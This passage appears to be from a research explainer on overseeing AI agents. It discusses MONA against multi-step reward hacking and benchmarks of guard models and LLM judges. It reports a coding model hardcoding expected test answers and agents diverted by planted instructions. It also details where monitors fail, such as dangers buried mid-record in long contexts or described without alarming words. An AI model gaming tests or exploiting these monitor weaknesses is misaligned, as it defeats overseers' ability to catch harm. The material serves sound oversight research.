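Farquhar and colleagues think it is worth giving up brilliant but incomprehensible plans when AI systems are far more capable than people, because nobody could tell those plans from harmful ones. In early 2025 they advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, whose hacks developers could still detect and fix.

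They also think the drawback may be smaller than it looks. Judging a plan is usually easier than devising one, the agent can explain its proposals, and an overseer can spend far longer on each step during training than in live use. In the discussion below Farquhar, Lindner and Shah's *MONA: Managed Myopia with Approval Feedback*, they add that an overseer can correct its own mistakes. If it wrongly approves a click on a restaurant's menu when the task is to book a table, it can see this in the history and approve going back, so the agent wastes a step but still books the table.

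This reply is convincing for routine tasks, where a wrong step soon becomes obvious. It is less convincing for the aeroplane, where the overseer may never learn that a better question existed. The experiments don't settle the matter, because the two language-model tasks had only two steps each and the researchers chose all three environments so that hacking would earn reward. Measuring the drawback properly would require long tasks on which ordinary training already works well.

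MONA also doesn't prevent single-step hacks. In the coding task, the model sometimes wrote a program that just listed the expected answer to each test. Developers therefore need steps small enough that the overseer can judge each one and no single step can do unacceptable damage. Byrnes agrees that the method removes the reward for multi-step hacks, but thinks a capable agent could still develop long-term goals of its own. Farquhar and colleagues say they can't rule this out.

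### The older case for supervising process

MONA develops a 2022 proposal by Stuhlmüller and Byun of Ought, a research organisation. They argued that developers should supervise how an AI system does a task instead of the outcome. A system that reviews scientific literature, for example, would break the job into short steps that people can understand and judge. Their two main reasons were that the results of long tasks are often too expensive or slow to collect, and that a capable system trained on outcomes will eventually game the evaluation.

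Later evidence supports the second reason. In the coding test, the model with ordinary training was hacking heavily after about 500 training steps, although nobody had suggested hacking.

However, scoring the steps is not enough to prevent this. In the coding and loan tests, the models with ordinary training received the same step scores as the models trained with MONA, but they still hacked because later rewards counted towards earlier steps. Byrnes had reached a similar conclusion before those experiments, that process supervision is safe only if training never passes a signal back through real actions and their consequences.

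The evidence on whether step scoring improves performance is mixed. The paper on DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in 2025, lists step scoring among its unsuccessful attempts. Cheng and colleagues later used step scoring to match the results of training on final answers in 30% as many training steps, but only by using the lowest step score instead of the sum. Both results come mainly from problems with answers that a program can check, so they are weak evidence about the long tasks that concerned Stuhlmüller and Byun, where nobody can collect the outcomes.

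## Can current judges read a long history and object in time?

A judge that reads the whole history still has to find the steps that matter. Language models released up to spring 2026 could often tell that a finished run had gone wrong, but they were much worse at finding the faulty step, and they missed most problems when they were given only the beginning of a run. A judge meant to stop an agent also has to object early enough to prevent the harm, but objecting too early can block useful work.

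### Noticing a bad run and finding the bad step

*HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models audit runs in which an agent goes wrong without being attacked. For example, an agent that is rescheduling a meeting might skip a confirmation and send private notes to the wrong contact. The test set has 596 runs averaging 24 steps, and 430 contain at least one risky step. Most of the runs are synthetic. A language model wrote a safe run and then changed one to three steps to make it risky, and the researchers kept only runs that all three annotators accepted.

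The models first had to say whether a run was safe, then find the risky steps and assign each to one of five types: going beyond what the user authorised, misusing tools, stating facts without evidence, skipping required checks, or losing track of what had already happened. A harder version had twelve narrower types.

The scores are based on F1, which ranges from 0 to 100 and is high only if a judge finds most of the bad cases and most of its flags are correct. The first column averages the F1 scores for unsafe and safe runs.

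| Judge | Safe or unsafe run | Risky steps found | Found, with one of five types | Found, with one of twelve types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained people | 91.0 | 89.6 | 81.6 | 73.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.3 | 59.4 | 45.9 | 36.1 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 80.1 | 55.9 | 43.6 | 33.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.1 | 56.6 | 44.7 | 36.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.4 | 56.2 | 44.4 | 33.6 |

From the first column to the second, people's scores fall by about 1 point and Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 21. The columns aren't on quite the same scale, because a judge that called every run unsafe would score 43 in the first, while one that named no steps would score 0 in the second. The human scores are somewhat inflated, since those people had trained alongside the annotators and the test leaves out runs the annotators disagreed about. But the scoring was generous to the models too, because any answer within three steps of the right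 one counted as correct.

More reasoning didn't solve the problem. Claude Opus 4.6's score on whole runs fell from 79.1 without extended reasoning to 75.3 with the largest reasoning budget, while its score for finding steps rose by only about 1 point.

Specialised guard models did worse when they used their own standard instructions. AgentDoG-Qwen-7B labelled 73.3% of the runs correctly, but labelling every run unsafe would have scored 74.6%. It recognised only 7% of the safe runs. ShieldGemma-9B had the opposite bias and caught only one of the 400 unsafe runs.

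A judge that is supposed to stop an agent has to decide before the run ends. Wang and colleagues simulated this by cutting each unsafe run just after its first risky action, then mixing these beginnings with an equal number from safe runs.

| Judge | Unsafe complete runs caught | Safe complete runs passed | Unsafe beginnings caught | Safe beginnings passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.5% | 75.7% | 40.3% | 93.5% |
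| Kimi-K2.5 | 83.0% | 84.6% | 39.8% | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85.5% | 67.7% | 40.8% | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 85.5% | 59.6% | 45.0% | 87.0% |

Each of these models missed more than half of the unsafe beginnings, even though the text ended with the risky action. The models also raised fewer false alarms, so part of the change is a shift towards answering "safe". Complete runs also give a judge more to notice, because the risky ones contain 2.3 risky steps on average and often show what the first mistake led to.

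### Do longer records make judges worse?

A run of 24 steps is short compared with many coding sessions, whose records often exceed 500,000 tokens. At first, the evidence seems to conflict on whether longer records are harder to judge.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *TraceSafe* that accuracy held up on longer runs. They took successful runs from a public test of tool use and edited each to introduce one of 12 risks, such as a leaked password or an invented tool. They then cut each run at the faulty step and showed the record to 13 general-purpose models and 7 guard models. Average accuracy stayed roughly level for records of up to 22,000 characters and then rose, and it was higher for runs of 15 or more steps than for runs of 5. The researchers suggest this is because short records consist mostly of tool descriptions, while longer ones contain more of the agent's behaviour.

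Judges get worse on much longer records. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 missed dangerous actions 2 to 30 times as often when 800,000 tokens of harmless activity came before the original record. Their instructions had been adjusted so that each model flagged fewer than 2% of harmless records.

These findings are compatible because they cover very different lengths. At about four characters per token, 22,000 characters is roughly 5,500 tokens, so the longer records had about 145 times as much text. Chen and colleagues also compared short runs with different, longer ones, which may have been easier for other reasons, whereas adding harmless text to the same record isolates the effect of length.

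Accuracy also depends on where the dangerous action appears. In the *TraceSafe* runs it always comes at the end, but in very long records, models did worst when it was in the middle. With 500,000 tokens before the relevant part and 100,000 after it, a model without extended reasoning caught only 5% of the dangerous actions. Claude Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning lost much less accuracy.

Checking the record several times during the run helps because the judge can read each action while it is recent. Reminding the judge after every tool call to look for dangerous actions also helped it find obvious ones, but not subtle ones.

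This favours step judges, since the action they review is always the latest. It helps less with cumulative harm, because a judge of the sixteenth watering also has to find the other fifteen, which may be scattered through hundreds of thousands of tokens. The tests on very long records didn't cover this kind of search, since they involved only dangers confined to a short stretch of text. The judge doesn't need to search if the state includes the water level or a count of waterings.

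#### A low starting point

Accuracy in the shorter runs was steady but not very high. When Chen and colleagues asked for a yes-or-no verdict, no judge averaged more than 62.8% across safe and unsafe runs, compared with 50% for guessing. Most guard models flagged almost none of the runs, while many general-purpose models flagged nearly all of them. Qwen3-1.7B, for instance, flagged 99% of the unsafe runs and all of the safe ones.

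Some models did much better when asked a more specific question. Qwen3-14B averaged 48% on the yes-or-no question and 84% when it had to choose between "benign" and four kinds of risk. Giving models written safety policies had a similar effect when they had to notice dangerous consequences.

Accuracy correlated strongly (about 0.8) with a test of how well models handle structured data such as tables and code, but hardly at all (0.05) with a test of how well they resist attempts to get round their safety training. Correlations across a small set of models are only suggestive, but these suggest that a norm model trained on short everyday stories may correctly judge that leaking a password is wrong and still miss a leak in a long record of tool calls. A developer could first have another model summarise the record in plain language, as long as the summary keeps the relevant details.

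### How well does a trained step judge work?

The guard model in *ToolSafe*, called TS-Guard, is a step judge trained specifically to read such records. It writes a short analysis before it answers three questions:

1. Is the user's request harmful?
2. Is the proposed action connected to an instruction that an outsider planted in the material the agent has read?
3. Is the proposed action safe, controversial or unsafe?

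Its developers labelled 2,193 steps for training and used GRPO, the method that compares several attempts at the same task. Each attempt starts with a reward of 1 and loses a third of a point for every wrong answer:

$$r = 1 - \tfrac13\,(\text{number of wrong answers})$$

The first two questions make the model look for reasons an action might be unsafe. Training on all three gave higher F1 scores and fewer false alarms than training on the third alone.

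The table compares TS-Guard, which has about 7 billion parameters, with GPT-4o, a much larger general-purpose model from 2024. The table counts controversial steps as unsafe. The false alarm rates are derived from the accuracy and the share of unsafe steps caught, both of which the developers report.

| Source of the steps | TS-Guard: missed | TS-Guard: false alarms | GPT-4o: missed | GPT-4o: false alarms |
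|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | 3% | 46% | 4% | 78% |
| Agent Security Bench | 6% | 4% | 40% | 29% |
| AgentDojo | 11% | 7% | 0% | 62% |

TS-Guard is clearly better overall. GPT-4o caught every unsafe step from AgentDojo, but only because it flagged most of the safe ones too. TS-Guard's best result, on Agent Security Bench, is probably due partly to its training data, which included other parts of that benchmark. In AgentHarm, where many of the requests are harmful, TS-Guard flagged almost half of the safe steps. It may have learned to flag anything an agent does for a suspicious user, which would matter less than blocking an honest user's work.

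#### What should happen after an objection?

The developers then connected TS-Guard to working agents in two ways. In one, the run ended if TS-Guard objected. In the other, the agent read TS-Guard's analysis and could choose a different action. The results below are for AgentDojo, where text is planted to divert the agent from its task. "Harm" is the share of planted tasks that the agent carried out, and "work" is the share of users' own tasks that it completed.

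| | GPT-4o agent: harm | GPT-4o agent: work | Qwen2.5-14B agent: harm | Qwen2.5-14B agent: work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 56.2% | 26.9% | 17.6% | 42.6% |
| Objection ends the run | 1.0% | 20.8% | 1.1% | 36.5% |
| Objection goes to the agent | 1.2% | 42.8% | 1.8% | 42.7% |

Ending the run and giving feedback both prevented nearly all the harm, but ending the run reduced useful work by about six percentage points. Feedback avoided that loss, and the GPT-4o agent completed more work with it than without a guard, because the feedback brought the agent back to the user's task.

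On Agent Security Bench, the Qwen agent did better when it received an explanation along with the objection. It carried out 26.0% of the planted tasks when given only the safety rating and 7.0% when given the full analysis, while the share of its users' tasks that it completed rose from 52.5% to 58.1%.

These tests can't measure how much the guard interferes with ordinary use, because every one included an attempt to divert the agent. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a live test that included harmless cases, using a GPT-5.1 agent and simulated tools. Adding TS-Guard raised the number of unsafe cases that ended safely from 9 to 32 out of 48. It only slightly reduced the number of harmless tasks the agent completed, from 49 to 47 out of 52.

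However, TS-Guard's results provide little evidence about how well it detects cumulative harm. Its training data covers harmful requests, planted instructions, harmful tools and risky uses of harmless tools. At the reservoir, the farmer's request is legitimate, nobody has planted instructions, and the sixteenth watering uses the same tool in the same way as the first. TS-Guard has the history it would need to object, but its training did little to teach it to count the waterings. Zheng and colleagues' guard model, which checks both single actions and finished runs, gets the same kind of history and would also have to learn to add up the actions in it.

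### What counts as objecting in time?

The share of unsafe steps or runs that a judge catches doesn't show whether it objected at a useful moment. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *PASTABench*, measure this by marking two turns in each run. The *earliest-signal turn* is the first with a visible sign of risk. The *trigger turn* is the one at which carrying on would lead to irreversible harm. An objection at turn *t* is well timed if

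$$t_{\text{signal}} \le t < t_{\text{trigger}}$$

Suppose an agent is cleaning up a shared folder. The earliest signal would be a message that some files are marked as critical, and the trigger would be the agent's command to skip confirmation and delete the whole batch. A judge should object after the message and before the command.

The trigger can come long before the harm. If the irrigation agent can't turn the pump off, the trigger is turning it on, so a judge that waits for the level to approach 40 will object too late.

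Sun and colleagues tested 16 models on 1,139 runs. Each model read the record as it grew, one turn at a time, and the test ended when the model first objected. To earn full credit, the model also had to identify which of 13 kinds of risk was present.

| Model | Well timed, with the right risk | Too early | Too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40.7% | 31.1% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 39.4% | 31.7% | 0.7% |
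| DeepSeek-R1 | 30.5% | 43.6% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.8% | 64.3% | 0.0% |
| Average of all 16 | 28.2% | 46.6% | 0.4% |

The rows don't add up to 100%, partly because a well-timed objection that names the wrong risk falls into none of the three groups.

The judges' main problem was objecting before there was anything to object to. False alarms accumulate when a judge checks every turn, as they do under the worst-step rule. Only a tiny share of objections came late, but this is weaker evidence of good judgement than it seems, because a judge that objected to the first turn of every run would never be late.

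This result need not conflict with *HINTBench*, where models missed most of the unsafe beginnings, because the two tests differ. Models in *HINTBench* gave one verdict on each beginning, while those in *PASTABench* had a new chance to object at every turn. A language model also wrote the *PASTABench* runs to a pattern in which a visible sign always comes before the danger, whereas the mistakes in *HINTBench* may come without warning.

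Many models also seem to react to alarming words. When Sun and colleagues replaced such words with neutral terms, the open-weight models lost most of their ability to warn in advance, while the leading closed models kept theirs. A judge that depends on alarming words could object when one appears early in a harmless stretch, and could miss a harm described in routine language.

GPT-4o's first place deserves some caution because GPT-4o also made the first set of labels for the two turns. Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled the runs independently, and people then checked the results and agreed with 90.4% of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro was still among the worst performers, so helping with the labels doesn't guarantee a good score. Several of the models are old by late-2026 standards, and newer ones may have better timing.

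### Forecasting risk from the history

A judge that objects before the trigger has to predict where the run is going. A language model can do this by rereading the record at every step, but that is slow and takes longer as the record grows. DreamGuard, the guard that Lin and colleagues built, keeps a running summary of fixed size instead. It handles each proposed action in four stages:

1. A language model that doesn't change during training turns the request, the latest observation and the proposed action into lists of numbers.
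2. A small recurrent network combines these with its summary of the run so far and predicts the summary that would follow the action.
3. From the predicted summary, one part of the network estimates the chance that this action is itself hazardous. Another estimates whether the run is heading towards a hazard.
4. A fixed rule combines the estimates and lets the action through, holds it or blocks it.

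The network first learns to predict what the agent will observe next, then trains on runs with labelled hazards. If the first hazardous action is at step *h*, the target for the "heading towards a hazard" estimate in the three steps before it is

$$y_t = e^{-(h-t-1)/1.5}$$

The target is 1 at a hazardous step and 0 at any step more than three before the first. If the labels marked the sixteenth watering as the hazard, the targets would be:

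| Watering | Target |
|---|---|
| 1 to 12 | 0 |
| 13 | 0.26 |
| 14 | 0.51 |
| 15 | 1 |
| 16 | 1 |

The fifteenth watering gets the full target even though it harms nobody. The network is learning to recognise when trouble is close, which is different from judging whether the current action is acceptable.

Weak signs can be misleading, so DreamGuard smooths the second estimate over time in two ways, with a fading average and with an average of the last few steps. It then combines both averages with the estimate for the current action:

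$$S = 1 - (1-w_1p_1)(1-w_2p_2)(1-w_3p_3)$$

Here the *p*'s are the three estimates and the *w*'s are their weights. A single strong signal makes *S* high, and so do several moderate ones. For example, if each weighted estimate is 0.3, *S* is 0.66. DreamGuard holds the action if *S* is above a threshold, which the developers set using the highest score from each of a set of safe runs. If the runs in deployment resemble those runs, this controls the share of safe runs with at least one false alarm, so a longer run doesn't automatically mean more false alarms.

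#### How early does it warn?

Lin and colleagues trained DreamGuard on the SafetyDrift runs and tested it on other runs from the same source. It flagged 96.3% of unsafe runs before the first hazardous action, with an average lead of 3.63 steps, and falsely flagged 3.7% of safe runs. The percentages suggest the test set had only about 27 runs of each kind.

This is less impressive than it looks, because a guard trained on the SafetyDrift runs could do well just by recognising the kinds of task that usually go wrong. DreamGuard's lead of 3.63 steps fits that explanation. Its training targets marked at most the three steps before the hazard as risky, so it often objected earlier than it was trained to, perhaps because it was reacting to the kind of task.

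DreamGuard's results were weaker on ASSE-Security, a set of security cases it had not trained on. It flagged 77.2% of the unsafe runs at some point, but only 34.8% before the first hazardous action. In many of these cases the danger appears suddenly, so there may have been nothing to detect earlier. The exact timing is also uncertain, because two people who independently picked the first hazardous step agreed only 79.6% of the time.

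Another forecasting guard, TRACES, objected before the hazard in 48.4% of these unsafe runs, but it also flagged 36.1% of the safe runs, compared with 9.8% for DreamGuard. A guard can warn earlier by objecting more often, so its early-warning rate is hard to interpret without its false alarm rate.

DreamGuard's running summary seems to help. Without it, DreamGuard flagged all of the unsafe runs in ASSE-Security but also 73.7% of the safe ones. Removing the estimate of where the run is heading had a smaller effect, lowering the share of early objections from 34.8% to 25.8% and raising false alarms from 9.8% to 24.9%.

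DreamGuard also takes about 25 milliseconds per check, while a guard that reasons in text can take several seconds. In the live test, 35 of the 48 unsafe cases ended safely with DreamGuard and 32 with TS-Guard. The agent completed 47 of the 52 harmless tasks with either guard. A difference of three cases is too small to show that forecasting protects better than judging the current action with its history.

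### The tenth watering or the sixteenth?

Suppose that after the ninth watering the irrigation agent opens a schedule listing sixteen watering days. This is the earliest signal that the village may run short, and the sixteenth watering is the trigger. By the *PASTABench* standard, objections at the tenth and the fifteenth watering are equally well timed. But if an objection ends the run, stopping at the tenth loses six harmless waterings and stopping at the fifteenth loses one.

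An objection to the sixteenth watering would count as too late because it comes at the trigger turn. A judge that checks actions before they take effect could still prevent the harm then, without losing any useful work, but it would have only one chance to object and may miss it.

Whether to wait depends on two numbers. Let *p* be the chance that the agent would really go on to a sixteenth watering instead of stopping at fifteen, and let *m* be the chance that the judge would miss it. Stopping at the tenth leaves the agent with 9 points. Waiting usually leaves it with 15, but if the judge misses a sixteenth watering the total is −14, which is 29 points less. Stopping early is therefore better if

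$$29\,p\,m > 6$$

Anthropic measured a 17% miss rate for auto mode on real overeager actions. At that rate, the left side is at most 4.9, so waiting is better even if the agent is certain to go on. GPT-5.5 missed 55% of the unsafe beginnings in *HINTBench*. With that miss rate, stopping at the tenth watering would be better if the chance of a sixteenth is above 38%.

The size of the harm matters just as much. If the penalty for the shortage were 300 points instead of 30, even the judge with a 17% miss rate should stop the agent early once the chance of a sixteenth watering passes 12%.

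But an early objection doesn't have to end the run. Before the tenth watering, the judge could tell the agent that the reservoir has water for only six more. If the agent takes this into account, the village is safe and the field still gets all fifteen waterings. If it doesn't, the judge can still block the sixteenth. The *ToolSafe* results suggest that agents often make good use of such feedback, but those tests involved planted instructions, not a total approaching a limit.
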